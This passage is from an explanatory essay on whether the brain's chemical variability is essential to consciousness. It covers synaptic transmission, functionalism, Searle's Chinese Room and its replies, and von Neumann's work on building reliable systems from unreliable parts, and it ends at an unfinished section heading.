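# Is neurochemical variability essential to consciousness, or a detail of how the brain computes?

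## What exactly is the question?

Neurons (nerve cells) communicate mostly by releasing chemicals onto one another. Each release is partly random, and the whole brain's chemical state also changes over minutes, hours and days as levels of hormones and other signalling molecules rise and fall. Every human experience ever reported occurred in a brain that works this way. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think experience depends on the chemistry itself. Others think the right computation is enough for experience, and that the chemistry is just the machinery the brain uses to carry it out. Much of the modern argument goes back to 1980, when the philosopher John Searle published the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

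People often treat two questions as one. The first is whether the brain's chemistry matters to consciousness. The second is whether variability in that chemistry matters, meaning chance events, slow drifts and chemical differences between people.

### Consciousness, computation and function

Consciousness here means subjective experience. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) defines the term by example: the sting of a pinch on the back of the hand, a tune hummed silently, the feeling of thirst. The early visual processing that extracts an object's shape from the light on the retina is also mental, but nobody experiences it. Schwitzgebel points out that no definition of consciousness by its causes and effects has won general agreement. Such a definition would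 not suit this question anyway, because it would assume from the start that chemistry can matter only through its effects.

Computation has several meanings, but most of this dispute relies on the one Alan Turing introduced in 1936, in which a machine works out the values of a mathematical function by applying a finite set of rules to a finite set of symbols. The neuroscientist Anil Seth keeps to this sense in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* because ordinary digital computers compute this way. Computations with the same result can still differ. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two programs that sort the same list into the same order by different step-by-step methods, either of which can run on different makes of computer. The paper therefore describes such systems at three levels, taken from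 the vision scientist David Marr: what goes in and comes out, the method, and the physical machinery.

Functionalism is the view that what a mental state does, rather than what it is made of, makes it the kind of state it is. The standard example is pain. In an admittedly simple version, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. On this theory, anything with an internal state that fits this pattern of causes and effects is in pain. The pattern is called the role, and the physical mechanism that fills it is called the realizer.

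The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* contrasts mousetraps with diamonds. One mousetrap uses a spring-loaded bar and another uses glue, but both are mousetraps because they catch mice. A diamond has to be carbon in a particular lattice, so a crystal of cubic zirconia would not be a diamond even if it were just as hard and clear. Functionalists think mental states are like mousetraps. The philosopher Ned Block frames the dispute over consciousness as one about whether the role (what a state does) or the realizer (the physical mechanism that does it) determines it. An abstract for the ESPP (2026) conference argues that the two are too entangled to separate in living, conscious beings.

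Computational functionalism adds that this role is a computation, so carrying out the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. If so, the same experience can occur in different physical materials that can run the computation, which philosophers call substrate independence. Seth notes that the converse does not follow, because experience might occur in several materials without being a computation in any of them. The opposing view, biological naturalism, is that consciousness depends on biological processes and not on computation alone. Searle and Seth hold different versions of it. Seth holds that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

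### One signal across a synapse

A synapse is a junction where one neuron acts on another. The signal arrives as an impulse, a large, brief swing in voltage that travels down the sending neuron's output fibre. At the end of the fibre, the impulse opens calcium channels. The University of Oregon's *9 Steps in Synaptic Signaling* gives the usual concentration of calcium inside the cell as about 100 nanomolar, far below the concentration outside, so calcium rushes in. It acts on a sensor protein attached to the vesicles, tiny membrane packets full of neurotransmitter. This makes the vesicles fuse with the cell's outer membrane and release their contents into the gap between the two cells.

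The gap is about 20 nanometres wide. At a typical excitatory synapse, the transmitter glutamate exceeds a concentration of 1 millimolar in the gap and dissipates with a time constant of roughly 1.2 milliseconds, according to Glasgow, McPhedrain and colleagues (2019), in *Approaches and Limitations in the Investigation of Synaptic Transmission and Plasticity*. Some of the transmitter molecules bind to receptors, which are proteins on the receiving neuron. This opens channels that let charged atoms through, shifting the neuron's voltage. Glutamate shifts it towards firing, and another common transmitter, GABA, mostly shifts it away. Transporter proteins then carry the leftover transmitter back into neurons or into neighbouring support cells.

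One such shift is usually less than a millivolt. Tuthill writes in *Synapses and Neurotransmitter Receptors* that a typical neuron in the brain or spinal cord receives input from several thousand others, and many excitatory inputs have to add up before it fires. A minority of synapses use no transmitter and pass current directly between cells. These electrical synapses are faster than chemical ones, but they cannot amplify a signal or turn excitation into inhibition. So the brain has two ways to pass a signal between neurons, and they are not fully interchangeable.

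How long a transmitter's effect lasts depends on the receptor. Some receptors are channels, and the voltage change they produce lasts about 1 to 20 milliseconds. Others start a chain of chemical reactions inside the receiving cell, and the effect can last many seconds, well after the transmitter has gone.

Neuromodulators and hormones act over longer distances and for longer. Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, describes modulators as molecules that act outside the synapse and change how neurons make, store, release and take back their transmitters. Endorphins and oxytocin can act in this way for hours or days. Hormones travel in the blood to cells that may be metres from their source. A fright makes the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which speeds up the heart and makes the liver release glucose. Oestrogen can alter the release of dopamine and serotonin in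 the brain. Neurons can also trigger the release of a hormone that later comes back and changes the firing of other neurons. Thagard concludes that whether a neuron fires depends on more than what arrives at its synapses.

Labels such as "transmitter" and "hormone" describe what a chemical does more than which chemical it is. Adrenaline, for example, is both. Acetylcholine acts quickly on skeletal muscle and slowly on the heart because the two tissues have different receptors for it.

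### Three kinds of variability

Random chemical events are the kind that usually comes to mind first. An impulse that arrives at a release site may or may not make it release a vesicle, and the chance that it does is the release probability. Glasgow and colleagues give the standard model of the average response to an impulse:

I = Q × Pr × N

N is the number of packets available for release, Pr is the release probability, and Q is the size of the response to one packet. In a made-up example where N is 10, Pr is 0.3 and Q is 0.2 millivolts, the average response is 0.6 millivolts. But if each packet is released independently of the others, about 3 impulses in 100 release nothing and about 15 in 100 release five packets or more, even though the impulses are identical. The model came from work on the junction between nerve and muscle in frogs, and Glasgow and colleagues warn that synapses in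 the brain are less uniform than it assumes.

Vesicles also release transmitter without an impulse. When experimenters block all impulses with the poison tetrodotoxin, they still record small responses at random moments, each probably caused by a single vesicle. Calcium channels that open by chance are part of the reason, according to *Nano-organization of synaptic calcium signaling* (2024).

Slow shifts in chemical state differ from noise, which here means variation that the input and the known state of the system do not explain. A brain with high levels of stress hormones responds differently than it did an hour earlier, but someone who measured the hormones and understood their effects could predict much of the change. A hormone surge therefore counts as noise only for an observer who leaves hormones out of the description of the brain's state.

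Brain chemistry also differs between people, which philosophers have discussed much less. Functionalists already allow for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in passing that the physical states that fill a given role may vary from species to species "or even from individual to individual". If two people both feel pain although their synapses differ chemically, then no one exact chemical setting is necessary for pain. Even so, every setting that works might have to be a chemical one.

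### Does the chemistry matter, and how?

"The chemistry matters" can mean more than one thing. In the short essay *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel sorts biological naturalists into two camps. Their opponents give a third answer.

One answer is that the chemistry matters as material. On this view, something that behaves like a conscious animal and has the same broad capacities, such as memory and perception, would still have no experience if it were made of the wrong stuff. Schwitzgebel thinks one might read Searle this way, though he finds most authors who might hold the view somewhat ambiguous. He sees it as a drawback that consciousness would then have no psychological function, since two systems could learn, plan and talk equally well while only one of them felt anything. Few people seem to hold the pure version, on which carbon has some inner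 nature that silicon lacks. Campero and colleagues suspect that defenders of biology would more often say that carbon is better to build with, because its bonds are stronger and it burns to a gas that we can breathe out, whereas silicon burns to a solid, the main component of sand.

That remark fits another answer, on which the chemistry matters for what it does. Transmitters amplify signals, modulators retune whole regions, and metabolism keeps cells alive. If experience requires some of these effects, other materials will support it only if they can produce them too, and perhaps none can. Schwitzgebel says that anyone who rules out computers in this way must show that some particular function is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers could not realistically achieve it. Thagard holds roughly this view. He argues that the variety of transmitters and modulators changes both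 the speed and the effective wiring of the brain's computation. He expects no computer to have anything like human consciousness, because he thinks it is closely tied to emotion and so to human brain chemistry. But he also cites a proof that chemical reactions can carry out the operations of a Turing machine. On his account the chemistry is itself a form of computing, so a computational functionalist could accept much of what he says about it.

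The remaining answer is that the chemistry is an implementation detail, meaning that once someone knows the higher-level state of the system, the chemical facts add nothing. A computer memory cell, for example, stores a 1 or a 0 as an electric charge that varies a little from cell to cell and moment to moment. As long as the charge stays on the right side of a threshold, its exact value does not help predict what the program will do next. Engineers design computers to keep the program separate from such physical details, but nobody designed the brain, and Seth thinks it is a mistake to assume that the same separation exists there.

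Suppose someone knows which neurons in a brain have fired and when. If also knowing the hormone levels and vesicle counts would improve the prediction of which neurons fire next, the chemistry is not a detail relative to that description. It might be a detail relative to a richer description that includes the level of each hormone as a number, and a defender of computation will then say that the hormone matters only through that number. Even a clean result would concern only the prediction of brain states. It would take a separate argument to show that experience goes along with the higher-level state.

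One can also reject computational functionalism without holding that neurochemistry is essential to consciousness. The neuroscientists Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, hold that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing. Their reason is the physical pattern of cause and effect in the hardware, not the absence of special molecules.

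### Why variability is a separate question

Someone can think the chemistry is essential to consciousness without thinking its randomness is. They might say that a brain with real glutamate and receptors would have the same experiences even if its vesicles released glutamate on every impulse.

The reverse position, that consciousness needs chance but no particular chemistry, is also coherent. Hilary Putnam, who did much to establish functionalism in the 1960s, took the best model of the mind to be a probabilistic automaton. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program of such a machine specifies, for each state and input, the probability of each next state and output. One instruction might be "in state A, on input 1, go to state B with probability 0.3; otherwise stay in A." A vesicle, a noisy transistor or a person with a ten-sided die could carry out that instruction,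 because it specifies the probabilities but not the material. Putnam's model does not imply that consciousness needs chance, but it is compatible with that view.

Likewise, an argument can depend on one kind of variability without depending on another. Thagard's case rests largely on slow, far-reaching signals and their ties to emotion, and it would be just as strong if vesicles always released their contents when triggered.

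### Needed for experience, or part of it?

An enabling condition for consciousness has to hold, in ordinary life, for consciousness to occur. A heartbeat is an enabling condition because the heart supplies the brain with oxygenated blood, and experience stops soon after the heart does. But a heartbeat isn't part of what experience is, and during surgery a pump can supply the blood instead. A constitutive condition is part of what consciousness itself is, as the carbon lattice is part of what a diamond is.

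Tononi and Koch list the release of acetylcholine in the cortex and thalamus among the enabling factors, along with the heartbeat. So a molecule may be indispensable to human experience and still be only an enabling factor, like the heartbeat. Acetylcholine's place on the list is open to argument, though, because it is there on the grounds that experience requires it, and experience would also require a constitutive condition.

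Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, explains why experiments have trouble showing whether brain activity is part of an experience or only supports it. If researchers block some activity and the experience disappears, the activity may have played either role. If the experience survives, the activity may still have been part of it, with something else able to take over. Miller thinks that blocking some activity while stimulating other activity might identify some of the activity that constitutes an experience, but not all of it. He is writing about neural activity in general, but the same difficulty arises for a single chemical or for noise. If someone removed all the randomness from a brain and experience vanished, the randomness might have been part of the experience, or it might only have kept the brain in working order, as the blood supply does.

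## Does the Chinese Room show that brain chemistry matters?

John Searle designed the Chinese Room to refute a claim about computer programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also reports a broader conclusion, that minds must result from biological processes. But the argument could refute the claim about programs without showing which biological processes matter, or whether chemistry is among them.

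### The man in the room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants can answer that he didn't. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gave the name "strong AI" to the underlying view that a computer with the right program really has a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for testing theories about the mind.

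Searle thinks a good way to test a theory of mind is to imagine that one's own mind works the way the theory describes. So he imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. They then give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers and the English rules the program.

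After a while he gets so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers just as well. But he understands the English stories and nothing in the Chinese ones. He has done everything the computer does when it runs the program. Searle argues that if this gives him no understanding of Chinese, it gives a computer none either.

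In 1990 Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, laid the argument out as three axioms and a conclusion. Put more plainly, they are:

1. A computer program is purely formal. It consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape (syntax).
2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, and words mean something to the people who use them (semantics).
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not the same as knowing what they mean, and is not enough to guarantee it.
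4. Therefore running a program is not what having a mind consists in, and is not enough for having one.

The room is there to support the third step. Nothing in the list is about brains or chemistry.

### Could the man host a second mind?

The most common objection is the systems reply. Its defenders agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say the whole system does. The man is only one part of that system, as the processor is one part of a computer. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

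In reply, Searle asks us to suppose that the man memorises the rules and the symbols and does all the calculations in his head. He could even work outdoors. Every part of the system is now inside him, yet he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

That last step is weaker than it looks, because much can happen inside a person without their knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball, where parts of our brains solve the equations needed without our being aware of it.

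Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested a related objection, the virtual mind reply, when Searle's article first appeared. It holds that the running program may create a new mind, which is neither the man nor the man together with his papers. Similarly, a games console can run one character who is clever and speaks Chinese and another who is stupid and speaks only English, though neither description fits the console itself.

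The philosopher David Cole supports this by considering what the conversation would be like. Suppose people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not be about Searle, whose memories, beliefs and tastes (apart from his willingness to work hard) have no effect on them. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, as someone with a different past who denies knowing any Chinese. If anybody in this story understands Chinese, that person has a different biography from Searle's, so Searle is the wrong person to ask. Memorising the rules doesn't change that. Cole and Ned Block both compare the result to multiple personality, with two people in one head.

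The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that following a set of rules could produce an understanding that has no effect on the consciousness of the person following them. That may well be implausible, but the virtual mind reply doesn't require proof that a second mind exists. If the man would be equally ignorant whether or not there was a second mind, his ignorance can't show that there isn't one.

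### Who is begging the question?

Each side accuses the other of assuming what it needs to prove. Searle says that defenders of the systems reply insist that the system understands only because it gives the right answers by running a program, and he built the example to cast doubt on whether that is enough. He adds that what his stomach does could also be described as information processing. If a program with the right inputs and outputs is enough for understanding, he sees no principled way to deny that the stomach understands things.

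Searle faces the same charge. The philosopher Tim Crane thinks that Searle in effect just denies the central thesis of AI, that thinking is the manipulation of formal symbols, though Crane agrees with the denial. Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar complaint in 1990, using the analogy of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is false, because the room stays dark only because nobody can wave a magnet fast enough. Similarly, finding no understanding when a person shuffles symbols by hand might not show that symbol manipulation can't produce it.

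Searle replied that the third step of his argument is a logical truth. The man in the room might get bored and decide that the symbols stand for chess moves, while someone looking in through the window might read them as stock market predictions. The symbols themselves don't determine which reading is correct. Searle says the comparison with light fails because electromagnetic radiation has physical effects, whereas a symbol, considered purely as a symbol, can only bring about the next step of the program.

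This is a good answer if the claim is about symbols in the abstract, but a running computer is a physical object in which one event causes another. David Chalmers makes the point with a parody described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The two sides disagree about whether the right kind of physical process is enough for a mind, and the chess example doesn't settle that.

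I think both accusations are fair against the strong claims, since nobody has shown that the system must understand, and Searle hasn't shown that it can't. Copeland's more modest objection still holds. The man's lack of understanding doesn't imply that nothing in the room understands.

### Water pipes in place of neurons

The objection closest to brain chemistry is the brain simulator reply. Its defenders imagine a program that copies every nerve firing, synapse by synapse, in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is reading the stories and answering the questions. They argue that if the speaker understands the stories, the program must too.

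Searle first remarks that this is an odd thing for a supporter of strong AI to propose, since the whole idea was that we could understand the mind without studying the brain. He then changes the room so that the man operates a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man follows his English rules for opening and closing valves, and after all the right "firings" the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the man could again do the whole thing in his imagination. In his view, the pipes copy the form of the firings but not what matters about them, their causal power to produce mental states.

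The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle could report not understanding in the original room, but with the pipes he relies on our sense that plumbing isn't the sort of thing that understands. Gottfried Leibniz appealed to a similar intuition three centuries ago, when he imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor inside would see parts pushing on one another, but nothing that explained a perception.

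But a visitor to an enlarged brain wouldn't see understanding either, only squirts of neurotransmitter at best. The inventor Ray Kurzweil turns Searle's argument around. He argues that the brain works by changing neurotransmitter concentrations, which are meaningless in themselves, so by Searle's reasoning brains can't understand anything. Searle would answer that we already know brains produce minds. That is a good reason to think that brains can understand and water pipes can't, but it comes from our own experience of having minds, since glutamate crossing a gap looks no more like understanding than water going through a valve does.

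### Simulated storms and real ones

Searle also makes the point by comparing simulating a thing with duplicating it. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. In 1990 he applied this to brain chemistry, imagining a simulation, accurate down to the last synapse, of how peptides (short chains of amino acids, some of which act as chemical signals) act in the hypothalamus. He thinks this would no more produce a mental state than simulating the oxidation of petrol would move a car.

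Later that year, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle used the example of cocaine, which he describes as interfering with the reabsorption of the transmitter norepinephrine. He imagines a computer made of beer cans arranged like synapses and bombarded with ping-pong balls in the same pattern as the norepinephrine. However exact the match, he says, no neurobiologist seriously believes that the beer cans must then be feeling a cocaine high.

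Some simulations, however, do seem to be the real thing. An artificial heart, for example, pumps blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Chalmers's proposal that a simulation of something is a real instance of it if being that thing depends only on how the system is functionally organised. A simulated storm fails this test because being wet depends on water. Whether simulated consciousness passes depends on what consciousness requires. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) says that an ordinary digital simulation may lack consciousness if consciousness depends on biological chemistry as such, but that a difference in material doesn't matter if it depends on a certain causal organisation. The paper agrees with Searle that following formal rules is not enough, and requires a physical system that really has the organisation.

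Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, still defend Searle's distinction, and they are right that an accurate description of a process need not be an instance of it. But the storm is evidence about consciousness only if we already know that consciousness is more like wetness than like pumping, so the comparison illustrates the view that chemistry matters without giving a reason to hold it.

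### Which causal powers?

At the end of the 1980 article, Searle says he thinks the program leaves out biochemistry. He considers the mind a biological phenomenon, as likely to depend on its particular biochemistry as lactation or photosynthesis is. He adds that no one would try to produce milk or sugar by running a simulation of the chemistry.

Searle leaves open whether something other than brain chemistry could produce a mind. He says that Martians might have minds although their brains are made of different stuff, and that whether they could is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can work with something other than chlorophyll. By 1990 he was calling it "up for grabs" whether only biological systems can think, and he allowed that silicon chips or vacuum tubes might turn out to do it. When the biologist John Maynard Smith attributed to him the view that a computer couldn't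 be conscious because it was made of transistors, Searle wrote to The New York Review of Books to deny it. In his view, another medium could produce consciousness if it had causal powers at least equal to those of the brain, just as aeroplanes don't need feathers but, like birds, have to overcome gravity.

Searle admits that this requirement is a tautology. Brains cause consciousness, so anything else that causes it must also have the power to do so. The requirement does not indicate whether that power belongs to the chemistry, the electrical activity, the wiring or some combination.

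Daniel Dennett had made this complaint in a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, writing for himself and Douglas Hofstadter. He pointed out that a program running on real hardware also has causal powers, such as the power to control an oil refinery. Dennett called these control powers, and reported that Searle had conceded in conversation that a computer could in principle duplicate all of the brain's control powers and so run a human body in all its activities. That leaves the question of what further powers the brain has and where their physical effects show up. If these powers are physical, other people should be able to detect them.

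Searle replied that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed while working on different principles, so two systems can behave alike even if only one has a mind. He also held that consciousness is a higher-level feature of the brain, as liquidity is of water, and not an extra juice that neurons secrete.

The locomotive example shows that things that behave alike can work differently inside, and the liquidity comparison explains how consciousness could be physical without being an additional substance. But we know which facts about water molecules make water liquid, and Searle can't name the corresponding facts about neurons. He comes closest with thirst, where he says that a peptide, angiotensin II, makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire, and that this firing causes at least some kinds of thirst. On that account, the peptide causes thirst by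 making neurons fire, so a functionalist can reply that anything else that made them fire in the same way would also cause it. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, takes a similar view of the brain in general. She thinks the information that the biochemistry carries matters to psychology, but the biochemistry itself doesn't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty, about evolution. If a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, natural selection could not favour understanding for its own sake. Searle could answer that selection had to work with the available materials, and that the chemistry producing the right behaviour in animals happens to produce minds as well. This answer would remove the puzzle but would not identify the causal powers that produce minds.

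### Giving the man dice and a dial

None of these rooms contains anything like the variability of a real brain, but it is easy to add some. Suppose the man is simulating the Chinese speaker's synapses, using a rule book that lists each site's probability of releasing transmitter. When an impulse arrives at a site with a probability of 0.3, he rolls a ten-sided die and simulates a release on a 1, 2 or 3. A dial on the wall represents the level of a stress hormone. When the dial is high, he uses a different table, in which the same site releases on any roll from 1 to 5. Following other rules, he turns the dial up after a simulated fright and then slowly back down. To simulate a different Chinese speaker, he uses another set of tables. The numbers are made up, but the room now has random events, slow shifts in chemical state, and differences between individuals.

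The man still doesn't understand Chinese, because the die and the dial just give him more marks to look up. Searle makes the same point about a television camera when he answers the robot reply, the suggestion that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot with senses and limbs. He says the camera only sends the man more symbols. The man can also still memorise the system with the die included, since he can learn a long list of rolls by heart before he starts.

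Defenders of the systems reply have no reason to change their minds either, since they can still say that the whole system, including the die and dial, understands. Cole's point about biography also holds, although the Chinese speaker who answers may now be short-tempered after a fright and word the same answer differently from day to day.

If we take the die away again and have every site follow a fixed rule, neither side will change its answer, so the Chinese Room can't help decide whether variability matters. If Searle's argument works, it works against every program, including the noisy one, so someone who thinks consciousness needs chance can't answer it by saying that the original room ran the wrong program.

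Copeland objects that the brain may have basic operations that nobody could carry out by following a rule book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests genuine low-level randomness as an example, since engineers design computers to avoid it. Searle assumes otherwise. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he reasons that a computer can simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a series of steps, including the brain, the weather and the New York stock market. If Copeland is right, a man with only a rule book can't do everything the brain does, so his failure to understand is no evidence about a system that can. But the objection gives no reason to think that randomness would help such a system understand.

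The Chinese Room gives slightly more support to the claim that chemistry matters. If Searle's argument succeeds, computational functionalism is false, and something about the brain besides its program must matter. Chemistry is one candidate, but so is everything else that a program leaves out, including the brain's electrical fields and the physical pattern of cause and effect that Tononi and Koch favour. Even Bishop and Nasuto, who think consciousness depends on physical processes grounded in metabolism, need further arguments about living things to reach that conclusion, and they stress that Searle never ruled out conscious machines.

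Other philosophers have tried to test the brain's causal powers more directly by imagining its neurons replaced one by one with artificial parts. Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a version in 1980, in response to Searle. Unlike the Chinese Room, it challenges the idea that brain chemistry matters.

### From understanding to consciousness

Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding, but thirty years later he described it as showing that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality (a mental state's being about something). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument doesn't directly support this change. Searle connects understanding to consciousness because he thinks a state with real meaning must at least be capable of becoming conscious. Someone who rejects that connection can hold that a program might understand Chinese without feeling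 anything, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

The argument applies to consciousness only if its third step instead says that following rules for symbols is not enough for experience. This is harder to present as a logical truth. The bored man can decide that the symbols stand for chess moves because symbols get their meaning from the people who use them, but a pain doesn't become a pain because someone interprets it that way. In the 1990s Searle tried to build a separate argument on this contrast. He said that whether something is computing depends on how an observer chooses to describe it, so even the molecules in a wall could count as running a word processor. Experience doesn't depend on an observer, so he concluded that it can't consist in computation. Chalmers and Block reply that a wall isn't a computer, because a computer would also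 have gone through the right steps if its input had been different. If Searle is right, his argument again rules out programs in general, with or without random steps, and again leaves open what should take their place.

The man's testimony is also much less useful when the question is about consciousness. He is a fairly good judge of whether he understands Chinese. But he is conscious the whole time, and we want to know whether running the program produces a second subject with its own experiences. If it did, he wouldn't feel those experiences, just as he doesn't feel another person's toothache. Memorising the rules would not obviously give him access to them. The virtual mind reply is therefore harder to answer here than it was for understanding.

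Some other replies to Searle are weaker when the question is about feeling rather than meaning. A camera and arms might give a robot's symbols meaning by connecting them to hamburgers and other things in the world, but it is less clear why that should make the robot feel anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that even a robot with these connections could lack feeling.

Block had already described a case that deals with experience directly in 1978. He imagined the whole population of China telephoning one another in the same pattern as the neurons of a person in pain signal one another, and asked whether the population could be in pain although no citizen was. Most people find this hard to believe. Cole counters by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious, and knows that its neighbours douse it with neurotransmitters and that it squirts transmitters back at them.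 He expects that the neurons would find it just as hard to believe that all this squirting added up to a conscious person.

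## Is chemical variability an error in the brain's workings, or does it do work?

Adding a die and a dial to the Chinese Room did not change either side's position. Removing chance from a real brain, though, might have physical effects that researchers can look for. There is evidence both that random chemistry is a defect the brain has to make up for, as an engineer makes up for unreliable parts, and that the brain uses it and would work less well with less of it.

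### Where the noise comes from

In a made-up example, a synapse has five release sites, and each independently releases one packet of transmitter with probability 0.3 when an impulse arrives. An impulse then releases 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 packets on average. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(5 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 1.02 packets, which is about two-thirds of the average. All five sites fail on 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of impulses, and three or more sites release on about 16%.

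A vesicle holds roughly 2,000 molecules of transmitter, but the number also varies with the vesicle's size and how full it is. The molecules drift at random across the gap, and a vesicle that opens directly opposite the receptors has more effect than one that opens off to the side. For reasons like these, the size of the response at many synapses varies by 20% or more of its average.

Ion channels, the protein pores that carry a neuron's electric currents, also open and close by chance. White, Rubinstein and Kay (2000), in *Channel noise in neurons*, give the standard deviation of the current as a fraction of its average:

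relative variation = √((1 − p) / (N × p))

If each channel has a 10% chance of being open, the current through 100 channels varies by 30%, and the current through 10,000 channels by only 3%. Channel noise therefore matters most in the smallest structures, which have the fewest channels. In a nerve fibre less than about 0.3 micrometres thick, a single sodium channel opening by chance can set off an impulse without any input. Below about 0.1 micrometres, these stray impulses would be so common that the fibre would be useless. The thinnest fibres in real animals are about that size, so noise seems to limit how tightly evolution can pack a brain's wiring.

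*A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* ranks the random arrival of signals at synapses as the largest source of unpredictable fluctuations in a neuron, followed by ion channels. Some of the synaptic fluctuation may not be noise in the sense used here, because a signal that looks random to someone recording from one neuron may carry information from an unrecorded part of the brain.

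### What averaging can and can't remove

A neuron with thousands of inputs doesn't depend much on any one of them. If 100 synapses like the made-up one receive an impulse together, they release 150 packets on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. The relative variation falls tenfold, from 68% to 7%, because it shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of synapses.

Averaging across synapses works well only if they vary independently. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.1, averaging 100 synapses cuts the variation about threefold instead of tenfold, and adding more synapses barely helps. Slow shifts in the brain's chemical state affect many synapses at once, so averaging preserves their effect while reducing the random variation that could obscure it. If a neuromodulator raises the release probability from 0.3 to 0.5 at all 100 synapses, the total rises from 150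 packets to 250, a change much larger than the random variation.

In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch says the mathematician John von Neumann used to ask about both kinds of variability. Von Neumann asked how he could still think, speak and walk after three glasses of whiskey or three cups of coffee, which were enough to change the thresholds at which his neurons fired. He also asked how anyone could get reliable results from unreliable parts.

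A brain circuit can keep working despite the effects of coffee by relying on comparisons. If a circuit picks whichever of two neurons is firing faster, it will still pick the same one when coffee makes both fire 10% faster. Answering the question about unreliable parts takes more mathematics.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) starts with majority voting. Suppose three units do the same job and each gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two units are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Voting therefore reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

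That calculation assumes that whatever counts the votes never makes a mistake. In a brain it would be one more unreliable part. If each unit errs with probability η and the vote counter with probability ε, the error rate becomes:

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the vote counter also errs 10% of the time, the result is wrong about 12% of the time, which is worse than using a single unit. If the counter errs 1% of the time, the result is wrong about 3.7% of the time. Von Neumann also found that when one round of voting feeds into another and the counters err at least one time in six, the mistakes build up until the output is no better than a coin toss.

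He then describes a more practical scheme, which sends each message along a bundle of lines. The message is a yes if at least 93% of the lines are active and a no if at most 7% are. Anything in between is a malfunction. Extra parts push each bundle back towards having all or none of its lines active. With parts that err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3% of operations, but a bundle of 10,000 does so only two or three times in 10 billion.

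Von Neumann applied this to a human nervous system. He assumed 10 trillion basic parts, each active ten times a second, and allowed one serious error every 10,000 years. He calculated that this would require bundles of roughly 20,000 lines, which he thought impractical for the machines of 1952 but not unreasonable for components as small as the brain's.

Von Neumann was much less sure that the brain works this way. The scheme assumes that every neuron has the same constant error rate, whatever its inputs and history, and he called this unrealistic. He also pointed out that the nervous system mixes all-or-nothing impulses with continuous chemical processes. McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

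Von Neumann's bundles stop working if their parts err more than about 1% of the time, however many lines there are, and release sites can err far more often than that. A site with a release probability of 0.3 misses 70% of its impulses, so a majority vote among such sites would nearly always come out as "no impulse", even when one had arrived. But these sites rarely release anything without an impulse, so a neuron could detect impulses by counting releases. Out of 100 sites, about 30 release when an impulse arrives and almost none when it doesn't. A neuron that responded to 15 or more releases would miss fewer than one impulse in 1,000.

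If the brain copes with its random chemistry in this way, the randomness resembles the small differences in charge between a computer's memory cells. The brain needs extra parts to overcome the noise, and a machine with better parts could work without the noise or the extra parts.

### Precise neurons in a noisy network

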